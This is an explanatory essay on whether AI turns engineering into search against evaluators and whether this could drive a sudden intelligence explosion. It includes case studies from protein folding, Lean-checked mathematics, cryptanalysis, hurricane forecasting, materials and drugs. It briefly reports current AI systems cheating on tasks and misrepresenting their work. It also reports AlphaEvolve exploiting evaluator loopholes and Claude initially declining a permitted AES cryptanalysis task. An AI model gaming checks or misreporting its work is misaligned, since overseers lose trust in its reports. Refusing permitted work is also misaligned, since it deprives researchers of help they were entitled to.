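# Machine intelligence, engineering bottlenecks and the case for a sudden takeoff

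## The two claims and the terms they use

Two claims about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often appear together in debates about how fast it could change the world. The first, about engineering, is that capable enough AI would make physical and technical problems cheap to solve, because a computer could search through possible designs and check them in simulation, and people would seldom have to build a thing to find out whether it works. The second, about AI itself, is that cheap computing power could cause machine intelligence to appear abruptly, or to improve explosively once it exists.

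A person can accept one claim and reject the other, but together they form a loop. Cheap computing power yields machine intelligence, which makes engineering cheap. Chips, chip factories and power stations are products of engineering, so cheap engineering yields more computing power, which yields more machine intelligence.

Any step in that loop could fail. Computers might become very cheap while nobody works out how to make them think. An AI might design an excellent chip in an afternoon, then wait years for a factory to make it. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) wrote in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* that if nobody could automate the design work behind better hardware, progress in hardware would level off, and the world would end up with very powerful computers but no runaway improvement.

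In a shorter loop that needs no new factories, AI systems can improve the algorithms, data and code that go into AI, and the improved system can go straight back to work on the same chips. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) focus on this loop. They point out that AI is quickly getting better at this kind of research, and that developers can use a software improvement almost at once, whereas new hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction. If they are right, the fastest route to an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on the engineering claim. That claim still matters afterwards, for what a far more capable AI could build.

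### Basic terms

An *engineering bottleneck* is the step that limits how quickly or cheaply people can make a technology work. A *programming problem* is one that a computer can solve by searching for solutions and checking them, with little or no physical testing. The checking requires an *evaluator*, a program such as a simulator or proof checker that scores candidate solutions without anyone building them.

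Chip layout is an early case of a bottleneck that became a programming problem. Designers once spent months designing a circuit and arranging its parts on a chip. Eric Drexler reported in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that by the mid-1980s they could often give a specification to a program called a silicon compiler. The program produced a detailed design ready for manufacture, though making the chip still required a factory.

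*Compute* is computing power, measured in operations or in the chips that perform them. AI developers use it to train models and to run them. A model begins as a huge collection of numbers, and *training* uses large amounts of data to adjust them until the model performs well. This can take three months or more for the largest models. *Running* a model, or inference, means using the finished numbers to produce answers. Each model is trained once, but running it takes more compute with every answer and every extra copy.

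That difference explains why a single breakthrough could create a very large AI workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, so the range is 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will need no more compute to run than today's models do, and nobody knows yet whether that is true. A *hardware overhang* is existing compute beyond what one human-level AI needs, which allows many copies, or faster ones, to run at once.

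*Hardware progress* means more chips and better ones. *Software progress* means improvements in algorithms, data and training methods that get more ability from the same compute. Some software improvements let a model run on less compute, so a developer can run more copies. Others make training more efficient, so the same chips can produce a more capable model. It is hard to say how many extra copies would be worth one step up in ability, because a very large number of mediocre researchers might never replace one brilliant one. Chan and colleagues admit they have no settled way to put both gains on one scale.

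*Takeoff* is the passage, however long, from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. *AI Takeoff*, an entry in the online forum LessWrong's wiki, describes a "soft" takeoff as lasting years or decades. A *sudden takeoff*, which many writers call "hard", happens so fast that people get little warning or time to react. People who use the term usually mean days to months.

An *intelligence explosion* occurs when AI speeds up AI progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less. A takeoff could be quick without one, for instance if a new method arrived when a lot of spare compute was available. An explosion could also begin before AI matched people in general, because it requires AI to be very good at AI research but not at other work, such as plumbing or diplomacy.

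### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good made both claims in a single paragraph at the end of *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a research lecture for IBM. He supposed that somebody had built a good enough machine, perhaps for $100 million, and had set it to designing a better one. An "explosion" would follow, he wrote, and people would hand "all the problems of science and technology" over to machines.

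Good also expected the change to be sudden, for a separate reason. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it neared some critical size, so the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many. He therefore favoured simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, which he thought would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. The premise about critical size has not held up well, because AI systems became useful and commercially important while still well short of human ability in most respects.

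Three years later Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, gave a different reason to expect a jump. He thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times more, but a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. If that machine were educated and asked to design a larger and more economical one, science would develop explosively, by which he meant far faster than ever before. He guessed the date would be 1978. An associate editor of the volume added a dissenting note that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make headway. This remains a serious objection to the engineering claim, because intelligence helps only where thinking is the bottleneck.

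The version that later writers quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Its steps are these:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

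Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge reproduces this condition.

The third step is stronger than it may look. If people built the first machine at the limit of their ability, and better machines are possible, then anything better than people at designing machines should be able to improve on that first machine. The argument has a gap, because Good's definition compares the machine with any one person, and no one person builds an AI system. A machine could be better than every individual engineer and still be less productive than the thousands of people whose work went into it. Running thousands of copies might make up the difference, but then the argument depends on the available compute as well as on how clever the machine is.

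The fourth step has a bigger gap, because the argument includes no rates. A machine that can design a better successor might need ten years to do it, and the next improvement might be even harder for the successor. Economists and AI researchers now use a growth equation to study whether each round of improvement comes faster or slower than the last. Good's argument also covers only the design of the better machine, not the manufacture of any new chips it might need.

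### From Solomonoff to the 2008 debate

When Ray Solomonoff wrote *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the cost of computing was halving about every four years. He assumed that the speed of this fall depends on the number of computer scientists, and that money can buy artificial ones. Once the artificial computer scientists equal the human ones in number, costs halve every two years, so the next batch is cheaper and arrives sooner. He started from the point where ten thousand machines with the computing power of a human brain would cost $100 million. With $10 million a year spent on more of them, his equations reached infinity in about eleven years. Solomonoff took this as a sign that the equations fail near that point, and estimated instead that the scientific community would be a hundred times larger by then. His argument depends on hardware continuing to get cheaper, and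 he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that new chip technologies would keep arriving.

Drexler, writing a year later, made the engineering claim in detail. He called AI the ultimate tool because it would help people build all other tools, and he imagined a machine that does a human engineer's year of design work every ten seconds. He thought experiments would slow such a machine less than one might expect, because designers would run them only where experiment was quicker or cheaper than calculation, or where basic knowledge was missing. He was confident of this because he expected engineers to build with molecular machines, whose products he thought far more predictable than forged metal.

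Vinge's 1993 essay tied the arrival of superhuman intelligence to the steady improvement of computer hardware. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also thought the triggering event would come as a surprise, possibly even to the researchers who caused it.

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the matter on a blog, and their exchange later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Both expected machines to do most of the world's thinking eventually, but they disagreed about whether one small project could get ahead so quickly that it outgrew the rest of the world.

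Hanson thought this unlikely, and his best example was Douglas Engelbart. In the 1960s Engelbart led a skilled team that set out to build computer tools and use them to build better ones. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones come from a wide community of builders and users. He granted that the scenario had some chance of happening and that somebody ought to work on it.

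Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools never changed the human brain, which did the inventing, whereas an AI that rewrites its own code would change the inventor itself. In *Hard Takeoff*, a post from the same debate, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that such self-improvement should either fizzle out, as each improvement fails to produce more, or run away. Progress at a pace comfortable for people would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, and he saw no reason to expect that. He did not think anyone could calculate the course in advance.

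The Engelbart case is good evidence about tools that people use, but weaker evidence about tools that do the research themselves, and neither man could cite an example of such a tool in 2008.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. At the developer Anthropic, according to figures that Chan and colleagues collected, the AI-written share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The best systems finish AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, up from a few seconds in 2023. Several companies therefore already do what Good described, setting a machine to work on its successor, though people still work alongside it. Even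 the low end of the estimate for OpenAI's compute is two hundred times Solomonoff's ten thousand machines, but no system is yet good enough to fill all those places. Current ones sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the level that would set off an intelligence explosion, but that the newest systems are probably getting close to it.

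## What turns an engineering problem into a programming problem

Silicon compilers could take over chip layout because a layout is already data, and a program can check it against known rules. Few engineering problems come in such a convenient form. A problem becomes a programming problem when it meets four conditions:

1. People can write the candidate solutions down as data, such as a circuit diagram, a list of atoms or a piece of code.
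2. An evaluator ranks the candidates accurately enough that the best ones work when somebody builds them.
3. The search for a good candidate fits within the available compute.
4. An existing process can make the chosen candidate from its description.

When a condition isn't met, people have to go back to physical work. A technique that depends on a welder's feel for the metal fails the first condition, and even a flawless design fails the fourth if no factory can make the machine.

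Mathematics and software come closest to meeting all four, because the finished product is itself data and nobody has to manufacture it. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is an example of such a search. The user supplies an evaluator, which runs and scores each candidate program. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, rewrites some of the better-scoring programs. The evaluator scores the new versions, and the best go into the next round. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried this on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solutions in most cases and beat them in several. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average, and on one of the easier problems, a few dollars' worth of model use was enough to beat the published record.

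AlphaEvolve meets the third condition by limiting calls to its language model, which are slow and expensive. The model usually writes a search program instead of proposing solutions directly, and the program can then test millions of candidates on its own at little cost. The method still needs a way to score candidates, and *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) points out that it works only in the parts of science that have evaluators.

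### Protein structure

Proteins are chains of small molecules, amino acids, and each chain must fold into a particular three-dimensional shape to work. Biologists know the sequences of billions of proteins, but *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that finding the shape of just one took months to years of laboratory work. A team had to produce enough of the protein, purify it, prepare a suitable sample and collect good data, and the attempt could fail at any stage. The Protein Data Bank is the public archive of these experimental structures. RCSB PDB, the American organisation that helps run it, assumes an average cost of $100,000 per structure on its *Impact* page.

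A computer could in principle work out a protein's shape from the physics of its atoms, but the simulations took too much computation even for medium-sized proteins, and the physical models weren't accurate enough. Google DeepMind instead trained AlphaFold on structures from the archive, and it also uses the sequences of related proteins as clues.

In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold in CASP14, a blind test in which entrants predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best entry's was 2.8 ångströms. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped assess the entries, found many of AlphaFold's models essentially indistinguishable from experimental structures (*The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, 2021). AlphaFold takes about a minute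 on one graphics chip to predict the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids.

A public database now offers predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) reports over 4.5 million users. At $100,000 each, 200 million experiments would cost $20 trillion. That comparison overstates AlphaFold's value because a prediction is less reliable than a measurement, but nobody was going to run that many experiments. In March 2026 the database also began to cover complexes, in which proteins bind together. *AlphaFold Database now includes millions of protein complex structures* (2026) reports that the database's operators calculated structures for 30 million complexes and added 1.7 million high-confidence predictions.

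AlphaFold still depended on physical work, but laboratories had already done it. They have been adding to the Protein Data Bank since 1971, and RCSB PDB estimates that replacing the archive's contents would cost more than $20 billion. A field without such an archive would probably have to build one before the same approach could work.

AlphaFold also solved a prediction problem, which is easier to turn into a programming problem than a design problem is. It predicts the shape of a protein that already exists. A designer starts from a job, such as blocking a virus, and looks for a sequence that will do it. A structure predictor can serve as part of the evaluator in that search by checking whether a proposed sequence is likely to fold as intended. The designer still needs to know which shape would do the job, and a laboratory still has to make the protein. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry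 recognised both achievements, which EMBL-EBI, the European institute that runs the AlphaFold database with Google DeepMind, listed separately in its headline as protein design and structure prediction.

Even the prediction problem is not completely solved. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions with experimental structures. AlphaFold attaches a confidence score to each part of a prediction, and about 10% of the positions with very high confidence were wrong by more than two ångströms. When laboratories crystallise the same protein in two different ways, only about 5% of positions differ by that much. The version tested also ignores other molecules bound to the protein and the conditions around it. An error of one ångström hardly matters to a biologist comparing distantly related proteins, but it can mislead a chemist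 working out exactly how a drug fits.

Terwilliger and colleagues therefore advise biologists to treat the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and check the important details by experiment. Biologists still deposited more than 20,000 new experimental structures in 2025, and RCSB PDB's *Milestone* (2025) gives AI modelling tools part of the credit. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024) also lists speeding up experiments among AlphaFold's uses.

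The gap is much bigger in medicine. Knowing the shape of a protein involved in a disease helps chemists look for a molecule that binds to it. But the molecule must also reach the right tissue, avoid doing serious harm, and make patients better. No program can yet judge all this well enough to replace clinical trials. Drug discovery easily meets the first condition, since a molecule is simple to write down, but it fails the second.

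### How accurate the evaluator has to be

Suppose that one candidate in a million works. The evaluator never rejects a working candidate, but it wrongly passes one in a thousand of those that don't work. Although it is right 99.9% of the time, out of a million candidates it passes about a thousand failures along with the one that works, and engineers have to test them all physically to identify the success. If each test costs $1,000, a success costs about $1 million. With a false-positive rate of one in a million, about one failure passes for each success, and the cost falls to about $2,000.

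The general rule is:

failures passed per success = f(1 − p) / (t × p)

Here p is the share of candidates that work, t is the share of working candidates that the evaluator passes, and f is the share of non-working candidates that it passes. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) applies the same arithmetic to drug discovery, where each stage of testing multiplies the ratio of good candidates to bad ones by t/f.

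The formula doesn't include the total number of candidates. Ten times as much compute, used on ten times as many candidates, yields ten successes and about ten thousand failures, so the number of physical tests per success stays the same.

The rarity of success matters as much as the quality of the evaluator. When laboratories screen large collections of molecules for any activity against a target, they can expect about one active molecule in a thousand, according to *Computational design of substrate selective inhibition*. In such a screen, an evaluator that wrongly passes one failure in a thousand would pass only about one failure for each success. The same evaluator would be nearly useless if successes were a thousand times rarer, because it would pass about a thousand failures for each one.

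Combining two mediocre evaluators gives a very accurate one if their mistakes are unrelated. If each wrongly passes one failure in a thousand, together they pass only one in a million. But evaluators often share mistakes, because they rely on the same approximations or learned from the same data. Scannell and Bosley modelled a search in which the top tenth of candidates counted as good. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 to the final outcome needed 14 candidates for every good one it found. Three tests in a row, with correlations of 0.6 to the outcome and to each other, needed 70, and more of the candidates they passed turned out to be bad. A second test can even make the selection worse if it mostly repeats the first and adds little information about the outcome. Over much of the range they studied, raising a test's correlation with the outcome by 0.1 helped more than screening ten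 times as many candidates.

Software has the same problem when its tests are incomplete. A common way to improve a language model's results is to have it write many versions of a program until one passes the tests. Suppose 10% of its attempts are correct, and the tests wrongly accept 5% of the incorrect ones. Out of 100 attempts, the tests will accept 10 correct programs and an average of 4.5 incorrect ones, so an accepted program is correct only about 69% of the time. More attempts make it more likely that one will pass, but they don't make an accepted program more likely to be correct. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) show that this limit on accuracy holds however much compute is used. On two standard sets of programming problems, they found that the best number of attempts was often below ten when wrong answers were penalized.

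An imperfect evaluator can still be useful. *DrugGym* reports that, in a simulation of drug discovery with noisy scores, programmes that could make and test 200 molecules succeeded 7% of the time. The success rate rose to 73% when a computer scored 20 molecules for each one made. So an engineering problem can be partly turned into a programming problem, with a computer choosing what to test and a laboratory testing it.

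### Why harder search finds more of the evaluator's errors

So far the evaluator has only passed or failed each candidate. Most real searches rank the candidates and take the top few, which can be worse. A score combines the candidate's quality with the evaluator's error, so picking the highest scores also favours candidates whose scores are too high by mistake. A short list may contain no large errors, but a list of a billion probably will. If those errors are bigger than the real differences between good candidates, overrated candidates will take the top places.

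*Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* (Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet, 2023) measured this in docking, where a program fits molecules into a protein and estimates how well they bind. In its worked example, the program badly overrates one molecule in 100,000. A library of a million molecules then contains 10 of these "cheating" molecules, and a library of a billion contains 10,000. A laboratory that can test only the top 100 would waste 10 of its tests with the smaller library and all 100 with the larger one.

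When Lyu and colleagues docked 1.3 billion molecules against one receptor, the program used the wrong chemical form for over 98% of the 100 top-scoring molecules. Fixing such errors one at a time is hard because they are too rare to show up in small trial runs and differ from one protein to the next. It is easier to spread the tests over the top million molecules, many of which have nearly equal scores. In their model, this cut the share of false leads in very large libraries from 100% to between 25% and 50%. Rescoring the best candidates with a second program can also help if it makes different mistakes.

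With such precautions, bigger searches can still find better molecules. In *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, a screen of 2.6 billion molecules found more potent ones than a screen of 7 million had, though researchers tested only 34 molecules from the smaller screen. These huge libraries also meet the fourth condition, since they list only molecules that chemists can readily make. They now exceed 4 trillion compounds, according to *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*. There are around 10<sup>60</sup> possible drug-like molecules, so no computer will ever score them all, and search programs have to predict which ones are worth scoring.

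Systematic errors make even a small search less reliable. In a screen of approved drugs against bacterial proteins, *Molecular Dynamics-Guided Triage of Approved Drugs Against Escherichia coli Resistance Targets* found that docking scores favoured large molecules. Antibiotics already known to work ranked in the middle of the list.

A search that learns from its scores can end up exploiting the evaluator's errors. Docking a fixed library finds those errors only by chance, but a system like AlphaEvolve builds each round on whatever scored well in the last, so once it finds a loophole it will keep exploiting it. Georgiev and colleagues saw this "cheating phenomenon" when their evaluators had loopholes, and they concluded that the choice of evaluator was critical to the quality of the results. A more capable AI would presumably be better at finding both good designs and loopholes, so whether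 its designs work when built depends on whether the evaluators improve too.

### Robot laboratories and cheap designs

Automating a laboratory does not by itself turn an engineering problem into a programming problem. It lets the laboratory run more experiments with fewer people, but each experiment still takes as long as the chemistry or biology requires. At the Advanced Light Source, an X-ray facility in California, one experimental station is fully autonomous and produced its first protein structure in 2023, according to the facility. The station still needs a real protein sample and real X-rays, while AlphaFold predicts structures without either.

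Automated testing and prediction can work together. Eve, a robot that screens potential drugs, can test every compound in a library or use its earlier results to predict which ones to skip. Only skipping tests replaces physical work with computation. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* sets out the trade-off with data from 14,400 compounds. Each skipped test saves money, but a skipped compound might have been a hit, and each round of learning has its own cost.

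Making the early steps of development much cheaper doesn't guarantee a cheaper product either. In drug research, Scannell and Bosley report, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold in the 1980s and 1990s, and DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of developing each new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, and most of that money went on candidates that failed. Scannell and Bosley suggest that researchers had used up the diseases for which laboratory tests predict well what happens in patients, and were left with those for which the tests predict poorly. Their explanation is a hypothesis, and the figures end a decade before AlphaFold.

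## Fields where the change has happened and fields where it has not

AI has improved greatly since the period covered by Scannell and Bosley's drug cost figures, so recent cases are a better test of the engineering claim. Mathematics is the most favourable case, and robotics and manual laboratory work are the least favourable.

### Mathematics

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 open problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. That makes about 230 full solutions, or 6% of the problems it tried.

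Six per cent is a high rate for problems that had defeated specialists, some of them for decades, and each attempt was cheap. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of work by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium chatbot service. Leech and colleagues convert this, very roughly, to between $100 and $1,000. That estimate covers only the successes. If the failures cost about the same, all 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,000 to $11,000 for each of the 372 results.

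A few results cost far more. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for its earlier solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But most of the work was cheap, and it was also quick. OpenAI began training the model on 28 August, and OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems by 21 September.

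Mathematics has an unusually good evaluator in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. A wrong proof has almost no chance of passing, so f is close to zero in the formula for failures per success. A model can therefore try thousands of ideas without leaving mathematicians with many false proofs to sort through.

About 45% of the October papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers without any Lean code. One sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Another 14 papers needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal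 for research at this level.

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a particular statement, but not that the statement is the one mathematicians had in mind. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> when n is 3 or more. Someone who writes this in Lean in the obvious way gets a false statement, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>. People would soon notice that mistake, since nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that made the statement easier to prove than the real theorem would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof.

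This is much harder to rule out for some proofs than for others. One October paper proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in part of the region where they might have been. An AI proof of the full Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The Lean statement of the October result is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, so an expert can read it in minutes. The company Axiom's Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete catalogue of the building blocks of symmetry, is at the other extreme. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and in mid-November Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully.

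OpenAI's Lean code also covers less than it first appears to. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered more, and Xena saw no reason to expect the checks still to be done to fail.

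Finding a proof used to be the slow part of this work, but checking what it proves and understanding it now take longer. Even running the check can be difficult. Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which was 13 million lines long. The author's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

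Many mathematicians object to this new arrangement. More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a letter warning that the rush to solve problems threatens the purpose of mathematical research. OpenAI drew on an advisory group's publication guidelines, but declined the group's request that companies stop testing advanced problems on closed models. It said no because it wants to develop tools that speed up mathematics and other sciences.

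A proof is also a long way from a technology. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but had no doubt that some would come once people understood the new ideas or left the understanding to AI as well.

Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, raised a more basic doubt. The model might be a step towards general intelligence, or it might have succeeded through clever use of Lean in a field where answers are easy to verify, with no generality at all. Marcus thought OpenAI had published too little for anyone to tell which. Other fields offer some evidence, because their evaluators are worse.

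### Breaking codes

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message comes from its sender, designed to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview took about 60 hours and about $100,000 to find an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The one researcher who worked with the model was a theoretical computer scientist with no special expertise in this kind of cryptography, who mostly gave advice on managing the project.

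For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work needed to recover a key fell from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to attack, and nobody had put the scheme into use. Doubling the size of the keys would restore security but remove much of what made HAWK attractive. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes the episode as a sign of both the promise of AI and the difficulty of securing data against future threats. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after the announcement, according to PostQuantum.com.

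The same model also improved an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. The attack works only on a weakened version, with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling, and requires so much data that nobody could ever carry it out. Finding it cost about $100,000. Claude at first refused to try, on the grounds that AES was too well studied to improve on existing attacks, and a researcher had to send it several encouraging messages.

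The same model produced both results at the same cost, but they had to be checked differently. The HAWK attack is a program that anyone can run to see whether it recovers the key, whereas nobody can run the AES attack, so people had to check its reasoning. The model took a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers who weren't cryptographers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was right. Anthropic expects human checking to become a bottleneck across academic cryptography.

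Designing a secure cryptographic scheme is harder to turn into a programming problem than breaking one, because a single successful attack proves that a scheme is insecure, while no number of failed attacks can show that it is safe. Designers can often prove that breaking a scheme would require solving a particular mathematical problem, but they still have to assume that the problem is hard. They can use AI to attack their own designs and discard weak ones before publication, but this doesn't prove that the remaining designs are secure.

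### Forecasting hurricanes

A weather forecast is data about a physical system, so nobody has to manufacture it. Forecasters can score it against the actual weather a few days later.

Traditional weather models simulate the physics of the atmosphere on supercomputers. Google DeepMind's cyclone model learned instead from past weather and a database of historical storms, and Google's *How we’re using AI to help track and predict cyclones* describes its speed as unprecedented. A fast model can produce many possible futures for the same storm, which lets forecasters judge how uncertain its path is. One hurricane specialist had written a paper suggesting that path prediction might have reached its limits. After seeing an early version of the model, the specialist called its performance potentially revolutionary.

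The results appeared in *Nature* in August 2026. On storms from 2023 to 2025, the model's forecasts of path, strength and size gained an average of a day or more of lead time over the leading operational models. The abstract, quoted in Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts*, compares this gain to the previous decade's progress. A three-day forecast is now about as good as a two-day forecast used to be, according to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026).

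DeepMind's hurricane model has continued to do well on new storms, where models that did well on past storms can disappoint. According to *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026), it predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts in the 2026 season up to early September, by up to 30% at five days, and about equalled them on strength. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) describes a later storm, which is weak evidence alone but consistent with those averages. In early October, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed from the start to the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore near Destin.

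Like AlphaFold, the cyclone model learned from decades of measurements that other people had paid for. Each forecast also requires new observations, so satellites and weather stations are as necessary as before. An extra day of warning gives people more time to leave, but some towns still need to build sea walls.

### New materials

Materials science has a large gap between what a computer can score and what people want. In 2023 Google DeepMind published GNoME, a system that searches for new crystals. A neural network picks out promising arrangements of atoms, and a slower calculation based on quantum mechanics estimates their energy. A crystal counts as stable if it does not tend to break down into other known compounds. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reported 2.2 million candidate structures, of which about 380,000 were the most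 stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures.

The calculation is a real evaluator, and GNoME became good at satisfying it. More than 80% of the structures it picked were stable when checked with the slower calculation. But stability is a modest requirement. An engineer also needs to know whether the crystal would make a better battery and how to produce it. In an assessment of the list published in 2024, the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once. Many were small variations on known materials, and others contained rare radioactive elements that no manufacturer would choose.

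The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, automated the making of new materials. Its robots mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and took X-ray measurements of the results, and its software interpreted the measurements and chose the next recipe. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

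In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues re-examined the A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. They found two main errors. The software often misread the X-ray patterns, making mistakes an experienced chemist would have caught. The calculations behind the targets also assumed that each kind of atom sits in its own fixed place. In many real crystals, different elements share the same places at random, and about two thirds of the apparent successes were probably known compounds of this disordered kind. The robots mixed and heated powders day and night as intended, but the evaluation failed, both in choosing the targets and in judging the products.

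Automated laboratories have since done better on narrower jobs, where an instrument can measure the goal directly. In 2025 a team at North Carolina State University reported a system for making quantum dots, tiny crystals whose colour depends on their size. It keeps the chemicals flowing and takes measurements continuously instead of waiting for each reaction to finish, and it collects at least ten times as much data as earlier similar systems.

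In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that the model GPT-5 had designed experiments for a robotic laboratory that makes proteins without living cells. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures of ingredients, and the cost of making one protein fell by 40% compared with the previous best method. That was the only protein whose recipe they optimised, though, and people still prepared and loaded the supplies. AI made better use of the physical tests, but they were still necessary.

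### Drugs

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the target protein and to design the molecule. The company says it took about 18 months to get from choosing the protein to naming a candidate drug, and its chemists made fewer than 80 molecules in that time. Computation probably saved a good deal of laboratory work, though nobody ran the same project without AI for comparison.

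Insilico had its drug candidate by early 2021 but still had to test it in people. In a trial with 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result was encouraging, but only 18 patients took the highest dose, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts years. On 9 September 2026, Insilico gave the drug to its first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large study that regulators usually require before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

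On that schedule rentosertib would reach the market in 2029 or 2030, about nine years after Insilico chose the molecule. Even if AI had cut the 18 months of discovery to an afternoon, those nine years would remain, because doctors have to watch patients for long enough to see whether the drug slows their lung disease.

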